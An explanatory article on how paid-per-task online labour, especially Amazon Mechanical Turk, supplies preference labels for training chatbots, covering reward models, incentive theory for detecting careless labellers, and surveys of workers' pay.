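# Paid-per-task online labour as a source of human feedback for training AI: pay, quality control and gaming

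## How task marketplaces work and how their labels train AI systems

Paid-per-task online labour is work that people do over the internet in small tasks, each for a set price. A task marketplace is a website where buyers post tasks and registered workers choose which to do. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Amazon named it after an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" that hid a human chess master. Businesses used the site to transcribe audio, remove duplicate records and identify objects in photos. Machine-learning researchers used it to buy labels, which are people's answers to questions such as what a picture shows or what a sentence means. AI systems learn to answer such questions from these labels.

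To train chatbots, AI developers later needed another kind of answer, called a preference label. A person reads two AI responses to the same request and records which is better. Whether workers paid per task can supply these labels reliably depends on how the marketplace rewards and checks their work, and on what the developer does with the labels after buying them.

### One task on Mechanical Turk

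On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a buyer, called a requester, began by splitting a job into small tasks. In the site's own example, a job of categorising 10,000 images became 10,000 tasks that hundreds of people could work on at once. For each task, the requester set a price, a time limit, the number of workers who should answer it, and any conditions a worker had to meet. The price was a piece rate, a fixed sum per accepted task, however long it took.

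A worker picked a task from a list and accepted it, which started a timer. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, the worker could return the task without harming their rating. If the worker submitted an answer, the requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject it, and approval released the payment. If the requester did neither, the system approved the work automatically after a delay the requester had chosen.

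Amazon charged the requester a fee of 20% of the reward, and a further 20% when ten or more workers answered the same task. In one example on the Amazon Mechanical Turk price page, a requester posts 100 tasks, has five workers answer each one for 25 cents apiece, and pays a 5% surcharge to use workers with the site's top status. The requester pays $156.25 in total, of which the workers get $125.

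Rejection hurt the worker far more than the requester. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, a requester who had "good cause" could reject an answer and not pay for it. Amazon took no part in disputes, so the requester in effect decided whether the cause was good. A worker who objected could write to the requester and ask for a reversal. The requester owned the answer as soon as the worker performed the task, even if the worker had not yet been paid.

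*Rejecting Workers*, a help page from CloudResearch, which sold tools for running studies on the site, describes the consequences of rejecting an answer. The worker lost the pay and some reputation. The requester paid nothing for the rejected answer, but it still counted towards the planned total. Requesters who rejected a lot of work also risked bad reviews on the sites where workers shared their experiences.

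In *Approving and rejecting work*, Amazon Mechanical Turk advised requesters to reject work only when a worker had clearly made no effort, and not to punish someone for misreading the instructions. This was fair to workers, but it meant that requesters who followed the advice paid for wrong answers as long as they looked like honest attempts.

### The filters a requester could set

Each decision counted toward the worker's approval rate, the share of their past submissions that requesters had accepted. A requester could close a task to anyone below a chosen rate, and Amazon Mechanical Turk gave 95% as an example.

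According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's technical documentation page *QualificationRequirement*, the system showed every worker with fewer than 100 submissions as having a 100% approval rate, because one early rejection would otherwise distort the figure. A requester who filtered only for an approval rate of at least 95% therefore let in every newcomer. To keep newcomers out, the requester had to add a second filter on the number of approved tasks.

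Past that point, each rejection lowered the approval rate less for workers who had done more tasks. A worker with 95 approvals out of 100 dropped to 94% after one more rejection and needed nineteen approvals in a row to get back to 95%. A worker with 9,900 approvals out of 10,000 could have about 420 rejections in a row before falling below 95%. And since unreviewed work was approved automatically, a worker could have a high rate because requesters never checked the work. It would take data to show whether the rate identified careful workers in practice.

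Amazon chose which workers received the Masters qualification, and nobody could apply for it. It used statistical models to select workers with high approval rates, long tenure and varied past work, and could take the qualification away if their scores fell. Requesters could also filter workers by location, which came from the address the worker had given.

Requesters could also use a stricter filter and test workers directly. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* describes how a requester can post tasks with known answers, called gold questions, score each worker on them, and admit only those who meet a set accuracy threshold. This was the only one of these filters that measured whether a worker's answers were right, but it required the requester to already have the right answers.

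### One preference label

In February 2025, Lambert asked two AI models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and set the poems side by side in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* as an exercise for students. A paid labeller would read both and pick one. The form may also ask how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before training, leaving only the request, the chosen response and the rejected one.

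*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used an early version of the method, in which people compared pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behaviour instead of text. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded a pair if the person declined to compare it.

The developer then trains a reward model, which takes in a request and a response and puts out a single number, the score. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then:

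P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 labellers in 100 would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

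Training moves the scores towards the choices people made by minimising the average penalty over the whole dataset. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, the adjustment narrows the gap between the two poems' scores. Adjustments also shift the scores of similar responses, because the same parameters produce every score.

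In the last step, the chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. No labeller needs to see these responses, because the reward model takes the place of the people whose choices it was trained on. The chatbot therefore learns to produce whatever those people rewarded, for good reasons or bad.

### From simple labels to preferences

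Cheap piecework gave usable labels for simple tasks once buyers filtered workers by reputation and combined several answers to each item, which is known as aggregation. The case for buying preference labels from a crowd in the same way is that they are also short multiple-choice answers.

Good evidence supports the first step. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had ten Mechanical Turk workers answer each item in five language tasks that already had expert labels. They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82.

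| Task | Labels | Cost | Result after pooling workers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating emotions in headlines | 7,000 | $2.00 | On average, four workers matched one expert |
| Rating how similar two words are | 300 | $0.20 | Correlation of 0.952 with reference scores; an earlier study reached 0.958 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% accuracy; experts agreed with each other on 91% to 96% |
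| Saying which of two events came first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% accuracy |
| Picking the right sense of "president" | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% accuracy; the one miss was an error in the expert label |

Single workers were worse than single experts. On the headlines, one worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ratings, against 0.58 for one expert with the others. Pooling several workers' ratings made up the difference, though on ratings of fear even ten workers did not match an expert. Snow and colleagues raised accuracy on two of the tasks by another 4.0 and 3.4 percentage points when they weighted each worker's vote by that worker's record on items with known answers. A worker who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is reliably wrong gets a negative weight. They also trained simple emotion-recognition programs on both kinds of label. For five of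 the seven ratings, a program trained on one set of crowd labels did better on average than one trained on a single expert's labels.

They chose tasks that suited the method, and said so. Every question was multiple choice or asked for a number in a fixed range. They cut the event-ordering task from its original fourteen possible relations to two. The headline ratings best support the second step of the inference, because averaging worked even though how much anger a headline conveys is a matter of opinion.

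ImageNet, a database of photographs sorted into thousands of categories, showed that the method could work at a larger scale. It became a standard training set for image recognition. To build it, Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) collected candidate pictures from search engines. Most of the pictures were wrong for their category, so Mechanical Turk workers picked out the ones that showed the right object.

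Harder categories needed more votes per image. For each category, at least ten workers voted on a first sample of images, and the researchers used the results to estimate how far to trust a given pattern of votes. Two yes votes and no dissent made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. When a separate group of people checked 80 randomly chosen categories, 99.7% of the images kept after voting were correct. The check did not count good images that workers had passed over.

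Li (2010), who led the ImageNet project, estimated in the slides *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* that checking 40,000 categories at two images a second would take one person about 19 years. With more than 25,000 workers, the project went from no images in July 2008 to 11 million in April 2010. According to the slides, some workers did not read the category definitions, so the team added a quiz on them. The quiz was easy to write because each category already had a definition.

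The second step relies on a similarity between annotation and human feedback, which is that both end in a click. But *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes annotation, such as image classification, as mostly objective and human feedback, such as choosing the better response, as mostly subjective.

Preferences often have no correct answer to check against, so a buyer cannot write a gold question about, for example, two decent poems about goldfish. Lambert notes that the chosen response may only be better than the alternative, not right. A buyer can plant pairs in which one response is plainly broken, but a worker may pass those at a glance and still give no thought to the close calls. In mathematics, software can check the answers, so developers can build the pairs without labellers. AI models also now match people on many narrow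 labelling tasks, as Eckman and colleagues report, but can still fail on subjective ones, so human labellers are increasingly left with the work that buyers find hardest to verify.

Comparing two responses also takes longer than labelling an image. A worker can tell in half a second whether a picture contains a dog, so doing the task properly takes hardly longer than clicking at random. Two responses of 300 words each take two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, before any fact-checking. Someone who skims and clicks after ten seconds gets through fifteen times as many pairs in an hour and is paid the same for each.

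Workers who skim do not always answer at random, and this makes combining their labels less reliable. The weighted vote that Snow and colleagues used assumes that each item has a true label and that, given this label, workers make their errors independently. Workers who share a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response, violate the second assumption. In the pair above, 73% of careful labellers choose A. If half the labellers click at random, A still gets 62% of the votes, and the reward model learns the right order with a smaller gap. If that half always chooses the longer response instead, and B is longer, A's share falls to 37% and the reward model learns that B is better. More labels from the same crowd would make the model more confident in this wrong order.

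A buyer can't easily trace a fault in the finished system to the worker who caused it. Anyone can see a wrong animal among the Burmese cats and the votes that let it in, but a chatbot's tendency to give long answers comes from a reward model fitted to the average of every label in the dataset. The buyer can record each labeller's choices and compare labellers on the same pair, but an unusual opinion about a poem doesn't prove carelessness. Timing makes this harder. Lambert describes a typical preference-data contract as running for six weeks, and developers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Under Mechanical Turk's terms, the 30 days for rejecting the first batch would be nearly over by then.

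## What economic theory predicts when labels are paid by the piece

Piece rates reward speed, and the harm this does depends on how much time workers can save by judging carelessly. Suppose a worker earns $0.20 for each comparison of two AI responses. Reading and judging both responses takes 60 seconds, so a careful worker finishes 60 comparisons an hour and earns $12. Choosing the longer response takes 15 seconds, so the worker could instead submit 240 answers an hour and earn $48.

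Rejecting shortcut answers narrows this gap slowly. If the requester rejects a share r of them, the shortcut earns $48 × (1 − r) an hour, which falls to the careful worker's $12 only when r reaches 75%. Below that threshold the shortcut pays better, as long as the worker loses only the $0.20 for each rejected answer. The threshold depends only on how long the shortcut takes relative to careful work, because a higher price per comparison raises both hourly wages in proportion. On simple image labels, where care takes little extra time, even occasional rejections make careful work pay better.

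On a two-way question, a coin flip matches any reference answer half the time, so a requester can't reject three-quarters of the guesses. If the requester rejected every answer that differed from the more popular response, a worker who flipped coins at the same speed would still earn $24 an hour. A careful worker would earn only $8.76 on pairs like the goldfish poems, where 27% of careful readers prefer the less popular response.

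The loss of future work is a stronger deterrent. Suppose the requester bans anyone it catches, the worker has six weeks of full-time work left (240 hours), and the next best job pays $8 an hour. A ban costs the worker $4 for each remaining hour, or $960. An hour of shortcuts brings in an extra $36, so it is worth the risk only if the chance of a ban is below 36/960, or 3.75%. Higher pay strengthens the deterrent. At $0.40 a comparison, an hour of shortcuts brings in an extra $72, but a ban costs $3,840, so the break-even chance falls to about 1.9%.

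The threat of a ban doesn't deter workers who can open a new account or find another requester at the same pay, because they lose nothing. It also weakens as a contract runs out. At the original price, a worker with fewer than ten hours left earns more by taking shortcuts for an hour, even if a ban is certain to follow. Mistaken bans weaken the threat further. If careful workers face a 5% chance of a ban in the same hour, shortcuts remain profitable unless they raise that chance to 8.75%. So bans deter shortcuts only if the requester can tell careless labels from careful ones.

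### Paying for what the buyer can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides limited attention among several activities, some easier to measure than others. Pay tied to one activity draws attention away from the rest. Factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

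Their first proposition concerns a builder working on someone's home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without some of that attention. The best linear contract is then a flat fee with no reward for speed, because any such reward would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

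Preference labelling fits this description quite well. The buyer can count comparisons but can't see how carefully they were made, and careless labels are worth little. The proposition therefore supports paying by the hour. But it assumes that people will do some work without an incentive and divide their effort as the employer asks. An hourly wage removes the reason to rush without adding a reason to concentrate, and a labeller at home could leave the task open and watch television.

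Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an employer can limit distraction by restricting what else people do during working hours, and their theory predicts stronger performance pay for work done at home. For online labellers, the theory favours flat pay because quality is hard to measure, but it also favours performance pay because the buyer can't supervise them.

Their analysis of job design suggests a partial solution, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker ones. A buyer of labels could keep piece rates for image labels and hire separate people by the hour for preference labels. They also note that manufacturers that use piece rates often monitor quality closely. Whether a buyer of preference labels could do the same depends on how many answers it would have to check.

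### How many answers a buyer must check

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of a worker comparing pairs of responses. For each pair, the worker makes a real judgement with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin. A worker with η = 1 judges every pair, and a worker with η = 0.8 guesses on one pair in five on average. Two careful workers can still disagree, because people have different tastes.

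The buyer can't observe η directly, but it can ask an expert to label the same pairs and count how often the two agree. A guess agrees with the expert half the time. For a real judgement, the chance depends on how one-sided the pair is. Let p be the probability that a careful worker prefers the first response, and q the probability that the expert does. Then c is the average, over all pairs, of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), and the expected agreement rate is:

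agreement with the expert = (1 + cη) / 2

The value of c is 1 if everyone always prefers the same response and 0 if people split evenly on every pair. If the expert is as likely as anyone else to prefer each goldfish poem, c is 4 × 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.21, and even a perfectly careful worker would agree with the expert only about 61% of the time.

The buyer can instead show the worker some pairs twice and measure self-consistency. Careful people sometimes change their minds, and d measures how often. On a pair the worker judges carefully, the model treats the second answer as a random pick with probability d, so the two answers differ with probability d/2. This gives:

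self-consistency = (1 + (1 − d)η) / 2

Suppose the buyer wants to tell a worker with η = 0.8 from one with η = 1, with a 5% chance of error each way. If a and b are the rates the model predicts for the two workers, the usual normal approximation for the number of items is:

n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (b − a)]²

| Check | Expected rate at η = 0.8 | Expected rate at η = 1 | Items needed |
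|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, c = 0.21 | 58.4% | 60.5% | about 5,900 |
| Expert, c = 0.3 | 62% | 65% | about 2,800 |
| Expert, c = 0.9 | 86% | 95% | about 107 |
| Repeats, d = 0.3 | 78% | 85% | about 330 |
| Repeats, d = 0.1 | 86% | 95% | about 107 |

At c = 0.3, the buyer needs 2,800 labelled pairs to assess one person, because the difference to detect is only three percentage points. A careful worker takes about 47 hours to label them, and an expert working at the same speed takes another 47 to check them. The 107 repeats cost $21.40 at $0.20 each. An expert check on very clear pairs, with c = 0.9, needs just as few items as the repeats, which is the statistical case for gold questions.

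Liu and colleagues also calculated a lower limit on the error of any possible expert check, including an ideal test based on exactly how opinion divides on every pair. On three preference datasets, PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra, even the ideal test needs 100 to 500 items per worker to bring errors down to a reasonable level. On a fourth, Skywork, where most of the choices are clear, it needs far fewer. These numbers are approximate because they rely on estimates of how opinion divides, taken from reward models and ratings, some of which came from GPT-4. The 2,800 in the table is higher because a plain count of agreements gives a pair that splits opinion evenly the same weight as one with an obvious choice.

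They conclude that regular expert checks are impractical. If a worker labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to relabel a few hundred of them for each weekly assessment, and a buyer who can afford that many expert labels could hire experts to do the work. They recommend checking self-consistency instead, because it needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual tastes.

This recommendation depends on the assumption that careless workers choose at random. A worker who always chooses the longer response makes the same choice each time a pair appears, so their self-consistency is 100%. A fully careful worker with d = 0.1 scores 95%. Solving the formula for η gives about 1.11 for the worker who chooses by length, which is above the maximum of 1, so the test would rank this worker above everyone who reads the responses. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result.

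Some shortcuts are easier to catch than others. If the buyer shows the same pair again with the order of the responses swapped, a worker who always picks the one on the left will contradict their first answer. Swapping doesn't catch a worker who always picks the longer response, because they will choose the same response both times.

An expert check may not catch the length-chooser either. This worker agrees with the expert whenever the expert prefers the longer response. If that happens on 65% of pairs and c is 0.3, the length-chooser and a perfectly careful worker have the same expected agreement rate, and the buyer can't tell them apart by checking more random pairs. The buyer would have to check pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better.

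### Bonuses and sliding pay

A buyer with some measure of quality can tie pay to it. Liu and colleagues compared two simple contracts. Under a bonus contract, the worker gets base pay plus a fixed bonus if enough of the checked answers pass. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share that pass. They compared both with an ideal arrangement in which the buyer observes η and pays for exactly the quality it wants.

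With n checked answers, the buyer's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract and 1/n under the linear one. No contract improves on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore leaves about 44% of the original loss under a bonus contract and 25% under a linear one. These rates describe what happens as n grows large, so they don't show which contract is better for a buyer who can check only 20 answers.

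The bonus contract does worse because a strategic worker aims just above the pass mark. Suppose the buyer repeats 107 pairs, d is 0.1, and the bonus requires 98 consistent answers. A fully careful worker earns the bonus about 96% of the time, while a worker who guesses on 4% of pairs earns it about 81% of the time, so even a little guessing is risky. If the buyer repeats 1,000 pairs and keeps the pass mark at the same percentage, the fully careful worker passes almost every time, but the one who guesses on 4% of pairs still passes about 98% of the time, so the extra checking makes a little guessing safer.

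In the proof, extra care raises the chance of a bonus most when the worker is close to the pass mark, and hardly at all when the worker is far above or below it, so the benefit plotted against η is a bell-shaped curve. The worker cuts back on care until the benefit of a little more just offsets the extra effort. This happens above the pass mark, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n).

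In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) extended this result to a broad class of tests. If workers' effort were fixed, the risk that a good worker fails by bad luck would fall exponentially as the buyer added checks. But workers respond to the test by moving towards the pass mark, so the risk falls much more slowly. A buyer who wants workers to judge 95% of pairs therefore has to set the mark close to that level, and some workers who meet the target will still miss the bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues also recommend gold questions that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. In their small experiment, these distinguished accurate workers better than questions with dictated answers did.

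Under a linear contract, a little more care always raises expected pay by the same amount, because there is no pass mark. But the payments may have to be large. In the running example, care takes an extra 45 seconds, worth $0.10 to a worker who could earn $8 an hour elsewhere. If c is 0.3, care raises the chance of matching the expert from 50% to 65%. The buyer must then pay at least $0.67 per match to make care worthwhile, even if it checks every answer. With repeats and d = 0.1, care raises the chance of a match from 50% to 95%, and the minimum falls to $0.22. If the buyer checks only one answer in ten, both amounts rise tenfold.

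Workers who care only about their average pay don't mind large payments on a few checks. Liu and colleagues show that a linear contract reaches the ideal for these workers however few answers the buyer checks, provided payments have no limit in either direction. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could refuse to pay for a task but couldn't charge the worker for doing it badly. Most people also dislike uncertain pay. With c = 0.3, a perfectly careful worker misses 35% of the payments because their taste differs from the expert's. The buyer has to pay more overall to make up for that risk, which more checks would reduce.

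The model also assumes that each worker labels a fixed number of pairs, but task marketplaces usually didn't set one. At $0.67 per match and with no limit on tasks, a worker who guesses at random and submits 240 answers an hour earns about $80, while a careful worker earns about $26. To make careful work more profitable than guessing, the buyer has to cap the number of tasks or make sure that guesses earn next to nothing.

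### Paying workers to agree with each other

Experts are expensive, so economists have looked for ways to pay workers by comparing their answers with one another. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed paying people according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. The system converts each answer into a forecast of what another rater will say, then scores the forecast by a rule that gives honest probabilities the highest score on average. Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by switching strategy while everyone else reports honestly. The buyer can also scale up the payments until they cover the effort of forming an opinion.

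Other equilibria exist too. The simplest scheme pays workers whenever they give the same answer. If a careful worker finds the better response 80% of the time, two careful workers agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). If everyone picks the first response without reading, they agree on 100% and earn more for less work.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, corrected for this by subtracting the agreement that would be expected anyway. They estimate it from how often each of the two workers gives each answer on other tasks:

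reward = agreement on this task − agreement expected from each worker's usual mix of answers

If everyone always picks the first response, their actual and expected agreement are both 100%, so they earn nothing. Workers who flip coins also earn nothing, because their actual and expected agreement are both 50%. Careful workers who are right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs. If each response is equally likely to be the better one, their expected agreement is 50%, and they earn the difference, 0.18 units per pair. The buyer decides how much money a unit is worth.

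Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays workers more. This equilibrium is essentially the only one if there is even a small chance that someone trustworthy also answers each task. But they assume that each task has a right answer, even if the buyer never learns it. Miller and colleagues' method doesn't need a right answer, but, as Dasgupta and Ghosh point out, it treats the accuracy of anyone who answers as given. Preference labelling poses both problems, because the tasks often have no right answer and workers choose how hard to think.

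Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that a worker who makes no effort does no better than a coin flip, and a shared shortcut breaks this assumption. Suppose all workers choose the longer response, and it appears first half the time. They always agree, and their expected agreement is 50%, so each earns 0.5 units per pair, nearly three times what careful workers earn. If one worker starts judging carefully, and the better response is the longer one on 60% of pairs, that worker agrees with the others on 56% of pairs and earns 0.06 units per pair. No worker gains by being the first to judge carefully, so the shared shortcut is an equilibrium of this payment rule. The workers don't have to communicate, because they can all see which response is longer.

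Careful work may not be stable even if everyone starts out honest. In the same example, one worker who chooses by length while the others work carefully also earns 0.06 units per pair. That is a third of what the others earn per pair, but this worker finishes four times as many pairs and so earns a third more per hour. Raising the value of a unit doesn't help, because it raises both wages by the same proportion. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid this problem by giving each worker a fixed number of tasks. Both examples are deductions from their formula.

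Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove a more general version. They consider people who can either put effort into studying an item closely or effortlessly notice something superficial, such as the length of an essay. If payment depends only on what people report, two kinds of report that follow the same statistical pattern earn the same amount, and the superficial one saves effort. So for any such payment rule that doesn't rely on knowing in advance how honest reports are distributed, there are settings in which everyone does better by reporting the superficial feature. The theorem doesn't establish how common such settings are or whether workers would end up in that equilibrium. They report that people answered honestly in some experiments with peer payments but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

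A buyer who knows how honest reports are distributed has more options. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), study questions with two possible answers, the form most preference labels take. They show that a small change to peer prediction can generally make answering honestly pay more than any other equilibrium. A buyer of preference labels rarely knows the distribution in advance, because it is buying the labels to find out how opinion divides.

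Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks instead. The buyer compares a random fraction of answers with those of a trusted evaluator, rewards matches on them, and pays a fixed amount for everything else. Care becomes worthwhile when:

chance of a check × extra reward that care earns on a checked answer ≥ cost of care

Suppose care again costs $0.10, a match on a checked answer pays $5, and the expert agrees with careful workers 65% of the time and with length-choosers 55% of the time. Care raises the expected reward on a checked answer by $0.50, so the buyer has to check one answer in five. This is far less demanding than the audits in the table, because care only has to pay better on average and the buyer doesn't have to identify careless workers. Adding peer payments for the unchecked answers doesn't reduce the number of checks needed under any peer method that Gao and colleagues examined.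 The checks then have to be frequent enough to draw workers away from a shortcut that everyone else is using.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale required. The two papers disagree partly because Gao and colleagues minimised the number of checks and treated rewards as free. They had in mind students who grade each other's essays for marks, and their grading system worked well over three years in a large class. A buyer of labels has to pay rewards in money. It also has to limit how many tasks each worker can do, as a class does, or the fixed payment for unchecked answers becomes another piece rate.

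Spot checks also fail if a shortcut matches the trusted evaluator's answers as often as careful work does. For example, if experts agree equally often with careful workers and with workers who pick the longer response, careful workers earn no more per checked answer, and more checking will not make care worthwhile. To tell them apart, the buyer can check more pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better, but only if it already suspects that workers are judging by length.

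## What workers earned: wage records and surveys

Most workers on Mechanical Turk earned far less than the $12 an hour that a careful worker makes in the examples above. In the largest study of their logs, the median was about $2 an hour, partly because workers spent unpaid time searching for tasks and starting bad ones that they then gave up on. Contractor networks, the companies that now recruit and manage labellers for AI developers, often pay by the hour, but many of their workers report hours of unpaid waiting.

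### Mechanical Turk logs from 2014 to 2017

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used logs from a browser extension that workers installed because it showed them what tasks paid per hour. The extension recorded when 2,676 workers accepted, submitted or gave up 3.8 million tasks from 20,286 requesters. The researchers removed the fastest and slowest 5% of submissions, which could have come from automated scripts or tasks left open.

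Their simplest measure divides each worker's total rewards by the total time between accepting tasks and submitting or abandoning them. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 111 workers, or 4.2%, averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Experience doesn't explain their higher pay, since half of them had done 12 tasks or fewer.

Workers often accepted several tasks at once so that nobody else could take them. This measure counts the time those tasks spent waiting as work, which understates pay. It also ignores the time between tasks, which has the opposite effect. When Hara and colleagues merged overlapping tasks, the median rose to $2.11, and when they also counted gaps of up to a minute, it fell to $1.99.

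Workers lost the most time to tasks they abandoned. They gave up 12.8% of the tasks they accepted, and these took 45,778 of the 143,981 recorded hours, almost a third. The true loss was probably smaller, because these figures count overlapping tasks separately. Merging the overlaps cuts the total recorded time to 98,427 hours, so workers may have spent some of the "abandoned" hours on other tasks. The logs don't show why workers gave up, but possible reasons include broken forms, confusing instructions and fear of rejection.

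Gaps between tasks added about 4,600 hours, but this includes only gaps of up to a minute. In these records, a ten-minute search for a task looks the same as a break.

Workers lost very little pay to rejections. Of about a million tasks with a known outcome, requesters rejected 0.6%. In the earlier example, requesters had to reject 75% of shortcut answers for lost pay to deter them. At a 0.6% rejection rate, they could have done so only if fewer than about one answer in 120 was a shortcut. If shortcuts were more common, lost payments alone would not have deterred them, and the deterrent had to come from bans and damaged approval rates.

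The low median is also a poor guide to what requesters paid for judgement. A few requesters posted huge numbers of badly paid tasks, including one who posted 405,709. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour for submitted work, and the median requester $4.57. Copying text out of images paid a median of $1.13 an hour, while a group of tasks that included sorting images and rating articles and videos paid a median of $8.94. The tasks in this group are much more like preference labelling than copying text is, although about two-thirds of them were video evaluation.

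Workers couldn't easily tell in advance which tasks paid well. On average, a one-cent task paid about $2.06 an hour and a one-dollar task about $8.84, but the price explained only 18% of the variation in hourly pay between groups of tasks. A good reputation didn't guarantee better pay either. Tasks that required a minimum approval rate paid a median of $2.30 an hour, slightly less than the $2.45 for tasks with no requirements, but tasks that required a minimum number of approved submissions paid $4.14.

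The workers chose to install the extension, so they may not have been typical. The extension didn't record the content of the tasks or the right answers, so Hara and colleagues couldn't test whether workers who earned less made more mistakes.

### How one price becomes several wages

Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) measured unpaid time more directly in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*. They had 100 Mechanical Turk workers use another extension for a week, during which the workers completed 40,903 tasks. The extension recorded how long they were active on task pages and on the site's other pages, such as search results and earnings. The median worker spent 67 minutes a day on tasks and another 33 on unpaid activities. Counting the unpaid time lowered the median wage from $3.76 an hour to $2.83.

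Workers spent the most unpaid time on tasks that expired before they could submit them, a median of 4.5 minutes a day. Watching for new tasks and searching for them also took a lot of time. To keep their estimate low, Toxtli and colleagues left out breaks and time spent reading instructions, because researchers disagree about whether these count as unpaid work. They also didn't count time on other websites, although *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) notes that workers used forums to find good tasks. That paper cites a survey in which workers reported 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, or 23% of their working time.

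Workers with Masters status spent about 20% of their time on unpaid activities, against 43% for everyone else. They also earned a median of $13.80 a day, against $5.50. The sample included only 21 Masters workers, and their experience may explain the difference better than their status does. But if the status helped them find work, the risk of losing it gave them a reason to be careful.

Suppose a requester again pays $0.20 for each comparison of two AI responses. The price is the same for everyone, but the hourly wage depends on how quickly each worker judges and how much of the hour goes on unpaid searching:

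| How the worker spends one hour | Comparisons accepted | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds per comparison, no unpaid time | 60 | $12.00 |
| 60 seconds per comparison, 20 minutes of searching | 40 | $8.00 |
| The same, but gives up one task in eight halfway through | about 37 | about $7.50 |
| 90 seconds per comparison, 20 minutes of searching | about 27 | about $5.30 |
| 15 seconds per comparison (picks the longer response), 20 minutes of searching | 160 | $32.00 |

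A worker who spends 90 seconds on a task to check a fact earns a third less than one who spends 60. Both the 60-second worker and the worker who picks the longer response search for tasks for 20 minutes, so the latter still earns four times as much.

That changes if workers must search for 30 seconds before each comparison. The 60-second worker still makes $8 an hour, but the 15-second worker makes only $16. Shortcuts therefore pay best when a requester posts a large batch that workers can go through without stopping to search. Preference data usually comes in such batches because developers need many comparisons of the same kind.

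### US data workers in 2025

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for their 2025 report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the survey results may not hold for US data workers in general. Respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some judged AI responses, while others rated search results or moderated content.

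Workers earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Part-time employees, the largest group, earned a median of $14.60, and full-time employees $21. Independent contractors reported $20.50, but this figure comes from only 21 people.

These wages exclude much of the time workers spent waiting for tasks. Two-thirds of respondents waited at their computers for at least three hours a week, and 26% waited for more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours without pay makes $435 in 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. About a quarter of respondents also said they weren't paid for training, and 53% said they weren't paid for the tests they had to take to qualify for work. One worker described passing such a test and then getting no work.

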